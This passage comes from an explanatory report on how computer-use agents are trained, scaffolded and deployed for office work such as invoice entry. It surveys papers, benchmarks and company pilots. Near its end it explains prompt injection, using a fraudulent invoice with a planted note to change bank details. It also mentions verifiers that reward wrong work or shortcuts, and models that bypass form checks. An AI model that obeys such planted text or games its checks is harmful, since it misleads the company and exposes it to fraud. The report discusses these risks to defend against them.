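Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of chosen data, which can come from a single application. Software can collect some of that data automatically. Lin and colleagues built a system that explores data-centre management software by itself. One such program has sidebar icons whose functions even people can't guess without clicking. The system saves a snapshot of a virtual machine, clicks an element, has a vision model describe what changed, and restores the snapshot before trying the next element. If a click opens a new screen, the system adds it to the list of screens to explore.

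The researchers then transferred this knowledge to a model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. This model was small enough to run at a site with no internet connection, and it performed about as well on this kind of software as GPT-4o, a general model that is now very old. Knowledge of an application can apparently make up for a model's small size, at least on software the system has already explored.

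In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it completes them. This requires software that developers can reset thousands of times and a reliable way to tell whether each attempt worked, which real desktop programs rarely provide. Developers therefore build training environments, which are simulated applications where the model can practise. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate the task, the environment and the reward together. Its open collection has 32,122 tasks in 110 environments, of which 94 are imitation web applications and 16 are desktop programs.

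Some developers also train agents on live websites. Yutori, which sells computer-use agents, trained an early model on both live and simulated sites, according to its *Introducing Navigator*. Live sites expose the model to real delays and layouts, but developers can't reset them after a failed attempt, and a wrong click could place a real order.

### One training episode

Suppose a developer has built a copy of an accounting system. An agent must enter an attached invoice for 15,000 from Northgate Supplies, and the supplier list also contains a Northgate Supply. At the end, a checking program called a verifier inspects the database and gives a reward of 1 if there is exactly one new invoice with the right supplier, number, date and amount, and no other record has changed. Otherwise the reward is 0.

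1. The model attempts the task eight times from the same starting state, with enough randomness in its choices for the attempts to differ.
2. Two attempts succeed. Four choose the wrong Northgate, one types 1,500, and one stops before pressing Submit. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25.
3. The training program compares each attempt with the group by calculating *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, where *r* is the attempt's reward. The standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attempt scores about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58.
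4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to repeat the actions in the successful attempts and less likely to repeat those in the failed ones.

Wang and colleagues trained their models with GSPO, a method of this type. It gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so if a successful attempt includes a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too. The model has to be trained on many tasks before the useful actions stand out.

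If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) therefore combines practice with demonstrations of behaviour that a model is unlikely to discover by itself. Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. When the model can reliably solve a task, the company moves it into the imitation data and gives the model harder tasks to practise.

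A faulty verifier can reinforce an agent's mistakes. If it only checked for a new invoice of 15,000, an agent that chose the wrong Northgate would earn the full reward, and training would make that silent error more common. Before using a task, Yutori runs agents on it to find wrong work that the verifier accepts, correct work that it rejects, and unintended shortcuts to the right result. Wang and colleagues put an information barrier between the program that creates each task and the one that challenges it, so that the check has to follow from the task's meaning. They warn that using a vision model as the judge adds errors to the reward and makes training unstable.

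### Does practice carry over to unfamiliar software?

Several 2026 experiments tested models on benchmarks from outside their training data. In *RecreationWorld*, Bai, Deng and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba had their Qwen3.8-Max model explore running applications and write working copies of them. Automatic tests compared each copy's behaviour with the original's. The researchers kept 35,000 high-scoring runs, 7,000 each for Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web, and trained two other Qwen models to imitate them.

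Both models improved on all five outside benchmarks, by up to 17.9 percentage points, but that is the largest of ten results, and three of the five benchmarks test coding, not computer use. The researchers measured each gain against the first checkpoint they tested in that training run, and each model attempted each task only once per checkpoint. Some of the improvement may come from copying a stronger model, Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 34.8% on the researchers' own rebuilding benchmark, compared with 9.2% for Qwen3.7-Plus, one of the two models they trained. Training the same models on other work by Qwen3.8-Max would show how much the rebuilding exercise contributed. Bai and colleagues call their results "initial evidence", which seems right.

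*Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) tests reinforcement learning in synthetic environments instead of real applications. Its 341 generated tasks each require at least three types of interface and can take over 100 steps. Even GPT-6 Astra solved only about 60% of them. Two Qwen models, with 35 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained only in these environments and improved substantially on all eight outside benchmarks. This is good evidence that training can teach skills that aren't tied to one program.

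However, an outside benchmark may still test a model on familiar software, such as the spreadsheet program it trained on or a similar one. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoftwareGym*, warn that training on only a few real applications makes a model more likely to learn their peculiarities. They generated 182 applications to reduce this risk. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that a narrow range of environments limits agents as much as a shortage of tasks does.

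A more direct test uses software that didn't exist when the developer trained the model, so the agent can't have practised on it. For *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026), researchers built four new applications for competitions at a computer-vision conference, including one for exploring and selecting regions of a 3D scene. The same agent, running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, operated all four with a mouse and keyboard. However, the researchers designed the applications for this agent and gave it instructions for each, so an old insurance system with cryptic menus could be much harder.

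All this practice can be expensive. In a separate test of the rebuilding task on Windows by Bai and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $90 per run, or $42 with a more efficient set-up. At those prices, 35,000 runs would cost between $1.5 million and $3.2 million, plus the cost of discarded runs. Alibaba used its own model and may well have paid less per run, but someone also has to build and test the environments. Yutori reduces that labour by having agents explore applications and help create the tasks. It generated more than 10,000 tasks across hundreds of applications in two months.

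### Nova Act's 90% reliability

Amazon's *Building AI agents that actually work* describes how the company trained Nova Act, a browser agent that it sells through its cloud business, AWS. The model learned by trial and error in replicas of customer-record systems, travel sites and project-management tools. Amazon trained the model together with the software that runs it and controls the browser, and credits this combination for the agent's reliability.

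Amazon has cited a figure of about 90% for several different things. The early version of Nova Act succeeded more than 90% of the time in Amazon's internal tests of interactions such as choosing a date or handling a pop-up, according to The Decoder's *Nova Act is Amazon's foray into agentic AI that navigates your browser*. At 90%, a job that needs ten such interactions would succeed only about 35% of the time, if failures are independent.

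By December 2025, the figure applied to whole jobs, a much stronger claim. AWS's *Build reliable AI agents for UI workflow automation with Amazon Nova Act* promised "over 90% task reliability at scale". In a press release, Amazon (2025) put the claim more narrowly, as 90% for browser workflows "built by early customers". Those customers could refine their instructions step by step before putting a workflow into service, and they had little reason to keep one that didn't work. The figure is therefore closer to the success rate after a customer has chosen suitable jobs and adjusted the agent than to Nova Act's success rate on a new job.

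Amazon's launch posts don't give the number of customers or runs behind the figure, or explain whether handing a job to a person counts as a success. Even if the figure is accurate, a 90% success rate would leave 40 failures in a nightly batch of 400 invoices. The posts also don't compare Nova Act with the same model before it practiced on the replicas, so they don't show how much that practice helped. The best sign that the training carries over comes from a customer, the password manager 1Password, which got a single prompt to handle logins across hundreds of websites, though login pages are more alike than most web pages.

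In July 2026, Amazon closed the AGI Lab, which developed Nova Act, and began winding down most of its Nova models to concentrate on one new flagship, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*. Nova Act was to keep receiving maintenance, according to Li Jia of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, but staff were unsure what would happen to the Nova line. A company relying on a specialised agent therefore has to consider whether its maker will keep improving it, though the closure isn't evidence that the training failed.

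### Specialised models against general ones

General models have repeatedly overtaken specialised ones during 2026, but the specialised ones have been cheap and only slightly behind. On the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified, for example, the specialised Holo3 was well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April, but another general model, Claude Fable 5, had passed Holo3 by August.

Yutori's models followed a similar course. Yutori's *What's New* (2026) reports that in May its browser model, Navigator n1.5, scored 88.0% on a web benchmark that Yutori had made, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.0%. In August Yutori released Navigator n2, which has 27 billion parameters and can operate a whole desktop. The table gives partial scores on the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0, as Yutori listed them on 3 September.

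| Model | Type | Partial score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General | 70.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | General | 66.1% |
| Navigator n2 | Specialised | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 49.5% |

Navigator n2 roughly matched Fable 5, though Opus 5 was already ahead when n2 came out. The main attraction of n2 is its price. Yutori puts its cost at $1.46 per task, whereas GPT-5.5 cost about $26 per task in the benchmark's original tests. The saving depends on letting n2 take many steps. With a limit of 150 steps, n2 scored 45.5%, slightly below GPT-5.5, but with 300 steps it scored 62.0%, about 12 points above GPT-5.5. Yutori reported the n2 figures itself, and developers tested the other models under varying conditions.

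If a buyer cares only about the highest score, the results support the view that general models soon catch up. But a company with thousands of routine jobs a day may reasonably prefer a model that is a few months behind and costs a small fraction as much. It can switch to a newer model later if it hasn't built its own training data around the old one.

Yutori trained n2 on hundreds of applications, so n2's success is evidence that broad practice helps. It doesn't show that an agent needs training for each application. General models also get some of this practice, as Claude did before Anthropic first released computer use.

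Zhou and colleagues correctly predicted substantial improvement within 6 to 18 months, as the rise in OSWorld-Verified scores shows. They also doubted that agents had enough context to work well in enterprise software. The OSWorld 2.0 results fit that argument, since agents missed rules and approvals more often than buttons. But the benchmark uses public programs and imitations, so it doesn't directly test whether a general model could manage one company's customised SAP system. They also allowed that extra context might be enough without extra training.

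### Why a company's own rules are hard to train in

Suppose an accounts department puts the cost centre in a field labelled "Category 2" because the proper field stopped working after a merger. A new clerk learns this by asking a colleague. The developer of a general model has probably never seen the screen, and nothing on it would reveal the rule. An agent using Lin and colleagues' exploration method could discover that the field accepts a four-digit code, but not which code the department wants there. Zhou and colleagues note that a company's processes may exist only in onboarding videos or recordings, or be entirely undocumented.

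Developers can't easily copy the software either. Bai and colleagues left out applications whose main functions depend on a login or a remote service, because each one had to run reproducibly. This excludes much of the software that accounts departments use. A good replica also needs realistic supplier records, old invoices and the same validation checks as the original. Without those checks, a model could learn to submit forms that the real system would reject.

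Training an agent to use "Category 2" correctly also requires someone to write the rule into a verifier, so that correct use can be rewarded. Once the rule is written down, it would usually be easier to add it to the agent's instructions than to train the agent on it.

Companies' rules also conflict. One company may require a second approval for invoices above 10,000, while another with an identical form sets the limit at 50,000. An invoice for 12,000 then needs a second approval at the first company but not at the second. An agent can't learn from general training which company it is working for. Such training can only make it better at finding and following the local rule. The rule and the software may also change. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that agents therefore need to keep learning across changing environments, whereas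 much research trains a specialist agent for a single environment.

A company that still wants its own model can use Amazon's Nova Forge service to train a version of Nova on its own data and in its own simulated environments. The research institute Ai2 released open web agents with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters on 2 December 2026, and *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Wiggers, 2026) invites developers to adapt them to particular websites and workflows.

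This could be worthwhile for a site that has to work offline, or for a job so common that the savings from running a small model cover the cost of the replica and the verifiers. It would make little sense for the clerk with forty supplier portals, because building forty replicas would probably take more work than writing forty scripts.

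## What has to be built around an agent before it can run unattended?

An agent can enter invoices unattended only if the company writes down its rules, limits what the agent can change, and has something other than the agent check the results. These are part of what developers call scaffolding, which is everything they build around a model to make it do a job. Better models need less help finding buttons, but someone still has to tell them the company's own rules, such as putting the cost centre in "Category 2".

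### From the instructions to the audit log

An agent without the company's procedure has to guess at local rules, such as when an invoice needs a second approval and what to do about an open credit note. The company can write the procedure down, or a clerk can demonstrate it by entering one invoice while software records the screen. In tests on phone apps, *LearnAct* (2026) found that demonstrations raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 38.5% to 58.9% and a small specialised model's success rate on live tasks from 18.1% to 32.8%.

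A recording of a clerk's work shows the clicks but not the reasons for them. If only invoices above a certain limit need a second approval, and the recorded invoice is for 800, which is below it, the agent never sees the clerk tick the approval box. *ReUseIt* (Liu, Inala and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by having a web agent attempt many variations of a task, then using both its failures and its successes to write a procedure with checks and fallback actions. But repeated attempts would not reveal an approval limit that isn't shown on the screen, so a company usually needs written rules too.

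The software also has to turn the recording into something the agent can use. *UI-Mate* (2026) divides the recording into short subtasks, each with a goal and a test for whether the agent has finished. It leaves out the click coordinates, so the agent has to find each button on the current screen and can adapt if the button has moved.

Restricting an agent's credentials and permissions limits the damage when it makes a mistake. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, encrypts passwords and never exposes them to the model, so the model can't type one into the wrong field. The choice of account matters even more. If the agent's account can create draft invoices but can't release payments or edit suppliers' bank details, a misread invoice leads to an incorrect draft rather than an incorrect payment.

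For critical steps, developers can give the agent a fixed tool, a piece of ordinary code that does one thing. To submit an invoice, the agent would pass the supplier, invoice number, date and amount to the tool, which would reject an invoice with no date or with a number that already exists for that supplier. If the tool is the only way to submit, it also prevents the agent from bypassing the form's checks, which models often did on the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

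Code can also restrict the model's decisions. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) divides a job into steps that need no model, steps where a model picks from a list, and steps where it writes freely. If the model's answer isn't on the list, the run stops. In the invoice job, the model could choose only a supplier that exists, but it could still choose the wrong one, such as Northgate Supply when the invoice came from Northgate Supplies.

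That mistake would be a silent error, and catching it requires an independent check. After each submission, a separate program can read the new record from the database and compare it with the supplier's original invoice. Comparing it with the spreadsheet isn't enough, because a wrong amount in the spreadsheet would match the record. Asking the agent to check its own work is even weaker, because it may well misread the same digits again.

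Retries deal with temporary faults, such as a page that fails to load, but they can also cause errors. If the accounting system freezes just after the agent clicks Submit, the invoice may or may not have been saved. The agent has to look up the invoice number before it tries again, or it could enter the same invoice twice.

A hand-over rule should send an invoice to a person when the agent would otherwise have to guess, for example when the date is missing or two suppliers fit the name. The agent should also report what it has already done, so that the clerk doesn't repeat a step.

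Finally, an audit log lets people trace errors that the other safeguards miss. Microsoft's version stores screenshots and a timestamped list of actions, which staff can replay step by step. If a clerk finds an invoice with the wrong cost centre, they can use the log to find where the agent went wrong and which other invoices to check. But screenshots of invoices contain bank details, so the log is a security risk. Microsoft lets customers leave out the screenshots and choose how long to keep logs, from seven days to indefinitely.

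### Screen, page structure or API?

Designers can choose a different channel, such as an API or the screen, for each step. If the accounting system has an API, that is usually the best way to submit the invoice. An API call normally returns the new record's number or an error message, whereas an agent reading the screen can miss a brief confirmation.

Page structure is the next choice for web forms, but an agent that relies on it alone can fail when elements are missing from it. Li tested PreAct, his system for caching runs, and found that a phone drawing task failed with both models he tried because the drawing area was missing from the accessibility tree.

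It can make sense to have the agent enter an invoice through the screen and a program check the entry through a read-only API, so that a misread screen can't corrupt both the entry and the check.

There is only poor evidence on how much an agent's reliability depends on whether it works through websites or APIs. IBM's general agent, CUGA, completed 61.7% of tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of imitation websites. On AppWorld, where agents call APIs, it completed 73.2% of the normal tasks and 57.6% of the harder ones, according to Shlomov, Oved and colleagues in *From Benchmarks to Business Impact*. The two benchmarks set different tasks, so these scores can't show which method works better. A fair test would give one agent the same job both ways.

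### How run caching turns an agent into a script writer

Applied to invoices, PreAct's version of run caching would work like this:

1. An invoice arrives, and the system searches its library for a program that enters invoices. The first time, it finds none.
2. The agent enters the invoice while the system records each screen and action.
3. A model turns the recording into code. The supplier, number, date and amount become blanks to fill in, and each click becomes a description of the button to find. Before each action, the code checks that the expected element is on the screen.
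4. The system resets a test copy of the software, runs the code there, and has a separate program check the result. It saves the code only if the result is correct.
5. For the next invoice, the system fills in the blanks and replays the code without asking the model to choose any steps.
6. If a check fails, perhaps because a dialog has appeared, the replay stops and the agent continues from the current screen.
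7. If the agent succeeds, the system turns that run into new code, tests it, and replaces the old version.

The saved code is an RPA script. One of PreAct's programs adds a contact to a phone. After opening the form, it first checks for a text field with the hint "First name", much as a developer's selector would. The agent works only on the first run and after failures, so it mostly writes and repairs scripts.

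Step 4 is essential. Li ran PreAct on the same tasks twice, first with an empty library and then with the programs it had saved. The table shows the average change in the number of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Change with the check | Change without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone | 15 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Desktop | 6 | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| Web | 12 | −4.0 | −5.75 |

The web result was poor even with the check because the check rejected about 83% of the programs, leaving nothing to replay. When Li let the agent start over in those cases, the loss shrank to one task. The checks before each action in step 3 made a much smaller difference, 0.67 tasks out of 15, but the short test tasks rarely produced the surprises those checks are meant to catch.

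Step 4 is also the hardest to carry out in a real company. It runs the task a second time, which would enter the invoice twice unless the company has a test copy of its accounting system. To avoid this, Li suggests a read-only check of the result, a trial run in a sandbox, or a way to undo the transaction.

One recorded run is often too few to produce a reliable program. García-Carrasco and colleagues turned recordings of API calls into programs for three kinds of request and tried each on ten new cases. With a single recording, the program for changing alarms succeeded in 4 cases and the one for removing songs in 2. Those recordings contained only one alarm label and one comparison of years, which the model treated as fixed parts of the procedure. With three recordings, every program succeeded in all ten cases. The researchers warn that three won't always be enough. If a company's first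 three invoices are all in pounds, the saved program may lack the step that switches to the dollar form.

The library also helps little with unfamiliar work. Li built one from six desktop tasks and used it on 30 others. The agent solved 55.6% of them, compared with about 67% in a single pass without the library. The system sometimes picked a program for a different application because the two requests shared words such as "open" and "message". A wrong match could be worse in accounting, for instance if a request to cancel an invoice retrieved the program that enters one.

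### GPA, coding agents and mixed designs

*GPA* (Zhao, Liew and colleagues, 2026) describes GUI Process Automation (GPA), a Salesforce research system that builds a workflow from one human demonstration instead of using an agent. A language model labels the steps and identifies the values that will change, such as an amount. GPA then replays the workflow on the user's own computer with small vision models and no language model.

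GPA finds a field by its neighbours. Suppose that in the recording, the label "Amount" is 120 pixels to the left of an empty box. If the window is now 1.5 times as wide and its contents have stretched to match, the label should be 180 pixels to the left. More generally, if a neighbour was at an offset (*r*ₓ, *r*ᵧ) from the target, GPA expects to find it at

(*x* + *s*ₓ*r*ₓ, *y* + *s*ᵧ*r*ᵧ)

where (*x*, *y*) is a possible position for the target and *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ are the horizontal and vertical stretch. GPA tries many positions and stretches and keeps those where the neighbours turn up in the right places. This helps when a form has several identical empty boxes. It clicks only if the match is good and the best candidates cluster around one spot. Otherwise it waits and tries again, and eventually stops with an error.

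In a pilot with 16 desktop tasks, including expense claims and SAP forms, GPA succeeded every time and took 34 seconds on average. Gemini 3 Pro, working from a text version of the same demonstration, succeeded 89.4% of the time and took 329 seconds. These results are encouraging, but Zhao and colleagues developed GPA themselves and don't report how many times they ran each task. They also don't test what happens after a redesign.

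GPA can't make decisions. If a form has a pop-up calendar, GPA can pick only the date in the recording, because reaching another month takes a different number of clicks. Nearly every invoice has a different date, so this would be a serious problem for the accounts department. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent could call GPA as a tool. The agent would handle the calendar and use GPA for the rest of the form.

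Microsoft's advice to divide work between scripts and agents can also apply within a single job. The existing RPA bot runs the job and calls an agent only for the screens that change often. This is easier to introduce where the bot already works, and it limits the agent's errors to a few steps. Starting with an agent makes more sense for the clerk with forty supplier portals, who has no scripts.

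Companies can also use a coding agent, a model that writes, runs and corrects programs, to produce the script directly. In March 2026 UiPath introduced a feature that lets developers use tools such as Claude Code to build workflows that run on UiPath's platform. The feature has since become generally available, according to Deutscher (2026) in *UiPath introduces new workflow automation, software testing features*. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) argues that this kind of arrangement avoids a problem with generated scripts, which need the right programming language and libraries on every machine.

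A coding agent probably does much better if it can use the application before writing the script. Chen and colleagues tested their script-writing system, running on GPT-4.1, with different parts removed. The full system completed 51.7% of phone tasks. It completed 32.5% when it wrote code without first having an agent do the task, and 40.2% when it skipped the step that turns recorded clicks into descriptions of buttons.

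Their system also repairs its own scripts. When one fails, an agent works out why and finishes the task, either from the point of failure or from the beginning. A second model then revises the code and retests it on every earlier example. Without the agent's help in repairs, the success rate fell to 45.5%. The system made these repairs while building the scripts, so they are only indirect evidence that it could fix a script after a redesign a year later.

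If coding agents can do that, RPA programmes could grow much larger before maintenance takes up all their developers' time. The three developers in the earlier example could maintain at most 165 bots when each bot needed four days of repairs a year. If an agent did most of the repairs and a developer spent only one day a year per bot reviewing them, the limit would rise to 660. The review would still be necessary, because a repaired script can run smoothly and still enter the wrong data.

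### IBM's pilot

IBM's paper on its CUGA agent, from the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, is one of the few to measure scaffolding on a company's own work. It describes a pilot, although its subtitle refers to "enterprise production". CUGA used 13 sources of recruitment data to answer recruiters' questions, such as which job site to prioritise for a vacancy.

Despite its name, the Computer Using Generalist Agent (CUGA) didn't operate any screens in IBM's pilot. IBM switched off its browser control to meet company rules and restricted it to APIs that could only read data. The worst it could do was give a wrong answer, whereas an invoice agent has to change records. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that an agent could enter invoices safely.

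CUGA scored 87% on 26 test questions. No whole number of correct answers out of 26 gives 87%, so the figure must average several runs or include partial credit. CUGA gave valid answers on the first try 79% of the time, compared with 62% for a simple agent without the extra scaffolding. It lost 11 points without retries, in which it examines a bad result and changes its plan. Removing the part that keeps track of values from earlier steps lowered reproducibility by 15 points.

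With so few questions, 11 points is about three answers, and IBM did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. IBM also estimated, from simulations and limited feedback, that answers would take 2 to 5 minutes, compared with about 20 minutes by hand. Its staff trusted CUGA more because the scaffolding made it decline questions that its data couldn't answer, a benefit that a success rate may not reflect.

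### Will better models make scaffolding unnecessary?

Chen and colleagues ran three agent designs on the same phone tasks with three generations of OpenAI's models. Two of the designs, SeeAct and M3A, came from other researchers.

| Design | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SeeAct | 15.3% | 25.4% | 40.3% |
| M3A | 34.5% | 48.3% | 57.0% |
| Chen and colleagues' agent | 35.2% | 50.0% | 74.1% |

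A better model improved the success rate of every design, more than doubling it in the best case. But the gap between the best and worst designs also grew, from 20 points with GPT-4o to 34 with GPT-5. GPT-4.1 in the best design did better than GPT-5 in the worst. The comparison probably favors the researchers' own agent, and even GPT-5 is now an old model. Still, the growing gap suggests that better models were not making the design irrelevant.

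Li's results give more support to the view that some scaffolding is unnecessary. Hand-written rules to prevent common slips, such as tapping a field twice before typing, made almost no difference. PreAct solved an average of 11.0 out of 15 tasks with them and 10.6 without. Using a language model to choose the saved program worked no better than simply comparing the texts.

UiPath's founder, Daniel Dines, argues that language models have limits that he doesn't expect any coming technology to remove. Constantin (2026), in *UiPath's Dines says AI needs a manual and launches Cartographer*, reports his three reasons: models don't bear the consequences of their actions, they have memory but don't learn, and they aren't exact enough for payments that must be right every time. Dines concludes that companies need a detailed manual of how their work is actually done. UiPath sells a product for writing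 one, Cartographer, which it launched in September 2026.

Companies normally spend weeks interviewing staff to learn how they do a job and handle its exceptions. Cartographer gathers this information from AI-guided conversations and existing documents, then produces design documents and working automations. When an employee makes a judgement during the work, the system records it as a proposed change to the manual. A named owner must approve each change, according to 林 (2026), in *AI 時代免除冗長訪談！*, a Taiwanese report on Cartographer's launch. Without this approval, a favour to one supplier could become a rule for all of them.

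Dines has an obvious interest in making his point about the manual, but he is right, because even a more capable model has no access to unwritten rules like the one about "Category 2". His point about exactness is weaker, because a model can write a script that does the same thing every time. García-Carrasco and colleagues' compiled programs solved all 30 of their new cases, while the agent solved 29. The launch reports on Cartographer include no test of whether agents make fewer mistakes with its manuals.

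Scaffolding that makes up for a model's clumsiness will probably shrink, but the parts that supply company rules or limit authority will probably remain. An experienced accountant doesn't need to be shown where to click, but still works under an approval limit and leaves records for an auditor.

### Why text on a page can mislead an agent

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the user's instructions, the company's procedure and the text on the page as a single input, and chooses its next action based on all of it. Developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions, but this learned tendency can fail. Access permissions block a prohibited action even when the model attempts it.

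Much of the text an agent reads on a page should affect what it does. If a form displays "Tax number required", the agent should look for the tax number. The agent therefore can't ignore page text, and has to distinguish text like this from a sentence that someone has planted to change its behaviour.

Invoice work is particularly exposed to malicious instructions because outsiders write the documents. A fraudulent invoice might include a note that the supplier's bank account has changed and that the new details should be saved before payment. An agent might follow the note as part of its task, whereas a careful clerk would phone the supplier.

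A low failure rate protects less against attackers than against accidents, because an attacker can keep trying. If each fraudulent invoice had a one-in-a-thousand chance of fooling the agent, and the attempts were independent, a fraudster who sent a thousand would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Hiding passwords from the model keeps it from revealing them, but not from misusing an account that is already logged in. A second model that checks the work can be misled by the same malicious text if it reads the same page. Run caching reduces this risk because replayed code doesn't interpret the text it copies. However, an unexpected pop-up stops the replay and returns control to the agent, so an attacker who controls part of the page could create one deliberately.

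The safest approach is to assume that the agent will sometimes follow the wrong instructions, and to give it an account that can do little harm. The agent can draft invoices overnight, while a person approves new bank details and releases payments. This is harder to arrange for the clerk with forty supplier portals, because other companies control the pages the agent would read, and the clerk's employer can't set the permissions for its accounts on those portals.

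## Where are computer-use agents at work today?

Some companies use computer-use agents for routine office work, mainly collecting data from web portals, updating records and handling IT tickets. Nobody has published a reliable count of these companies. The big surveys cover AI or agents in general, and many agents write code, search documents or call APIs without ever operating a screen.

### What the big surveys count

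A quarter of US businesses use AI of some kind, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. In a May and June survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey, nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). The two figures don't really conflict, because more than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, which are a tiny fraction of all businesses.

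About two in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had moved past pilots and was scaling agents across the organisation. Among large organisations, 40% were scaling them in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller ones stayed at 22%. Across all industries, IT had the highest share of any single function, at 12%.

McKinsey defined an agent as an AI system that acts in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself. That definition covers both an agent that updates supplier records through an API and one that clicks through the supplier screens. The share of these respondents with computer-use agents at that scale is therefore at most two in ten, and probably far lower.

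In June 2026, Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work, produced 64% of the tokens that business customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. Token counts are a poor measure of agents' share of the work, because an hour-long task produces far more text than the answer to a question. OpenAI also counted all of Codex's output as agentic, whether or not Codex operated a screen. Nearly 75% of the messages in this category were about coding or about operating systems and other agents. The report lists computer and browser use as available features but gives no figure for how often customers use them.

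OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), which summarises the same data, highlights Codex's rapid spread outside engineering. Since February, weekly users had grown 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in sales and recruiting, compared with 5-fold in engineering. OpenAI doesn't give the starting numbers, so the growth in legal work could be from 10 users to 1,080.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools made for agents, notes that there is little evidence on which environments agents work in.

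### Agents in production during 2025

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues studied how companies run their agents by interviewing 20 teams and surveying developers of 86 agents in production or in a pilot (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). The interviewed teams used agents for insurance claims, human resources, customer care and diagnosing IT faults, among other things.

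Most of these agents had little freedom. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of the developers who answered a question about evaluation relied on people to check the results. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helped clinicians obtain insurance approval always looked up the patient's coverage, reviewed the medical need and identified risks, in that order. The model decided how to do each step but couldn't change the sequence. This design is closer to a script that uses a model for some steps than to an agent that plans the whole job from a goal.

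The list of case studies describes the work but not whether the agents did it through screens or APIs. In the survey, 93% of the agents whose developers answered a question about data types accepted text. Far fewer accepted images, and image support was one of the features developers most often planned to add. An agent that works from screenshots has to accept images, so probably only a minority worked that way. Some of the others could have operated web pages by reading their structure as text.

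Pan and colleagues recruited participants mainly through their own networks and events for agent builders, and they warn against treating their percentages as estimates for all companies. The study is also old for this subject. A founder who builds computer-use products told the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that models weren't good enough to use in production on their own until Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, three months after the study ended.

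### What operators told an investor

That quotation comes from *Can Agents Use a Computer Yet?* (Serafini, Amble and Zhou, 2026), which has the best recent descriptions of agents that do operate screens. As an investor, Andreessen Horowitz has an interest in this market growing, and the sample was not random. The article does not name the companies or give the number of interviews, and the firm says in its disclaimer that it has not independently verified information from third parties.

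The largest operation they describe belongs to a company that supplies data on consumer goods. It runs about 15 to 20 million automated interactions with retailers' portals each month. Hand-written code does the routine collection, which accounts for most of these interactions. When a retailer changes its portal, an agent takes over, finds what broke and repairs the code, often before an engineer has seen the error.

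The company told Serafini and colleagues that it had halved the team that maintained this code and moved people to other work. If so, the agent has reduced the maintenance that can stop an RPA programme from growing. The company didn't report how often a repaired script collected the wrong data.

At a global IT services company, 27 workflows using computer-use agents processed about 1,500 to 2,100 IT tickets a day, or roughly 55 to 80 per workflow. That is enough to be routine work rather than a demonstration. Serafini and colleagues don't report how many tickets the agents resolved correctly or how many went to a person. The company hopes to redeploy 20% to 25% of the staff on its low-margin contracts.

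The third example is a recruiting agency whose agent fills in an applicant-tracking system as soon as an interview ends. The agency uses a cheap model, well behind the leading ones, because it "does everything we need and does it well."

Other customers used agents to update customer records, log in to government and insurance portals, and process retail orders and contracts. Serafini and colleagues found nobody using agents for anything more sophisticated. Buyers cared less about the model than about whether the product reported the hours it saved and whether a junior engineer could run it. One person whose company ran millions of automated tasks a month didn't know which model it used.

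### Where the agents failed

Agents struggled with tasks whose results were hard to verify. Serafini and colleagues give two examples, which don't appear to describe particular incidents.

In one example, an agent copies payment terms from contracts into a company's business system and reads "net 60" as "net 30". The customer now has 30 days to pay instead of 60. Both are normal terms, so the record looks fine until an invoice goes out with the wrong due date. An independent check could catch this silent error.

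In the other, an agent submits an insurance claim and the portal confirms receipt. Two days later, an adjuster phones the office to check a policy number. A person who had filed the claim could answer in thirty seconds, but the agent doesn't know about the call, so the claim stalls. No check at submission would have caught this, because nothing had gone wrong yet. The same problem could occur if a customer's portal accepts an invoice and emails a rejection later in the week. The company would need to assign a person or another automation to follow up.

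Programming has fewer of these problems. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use Codex, points out that software development results are comparatively easy to verify. A developer can run a test within seconds of an agent changing the code, while an accounts department may not discover an agent's error until a supplier complains.

### Few named customers, and no audits

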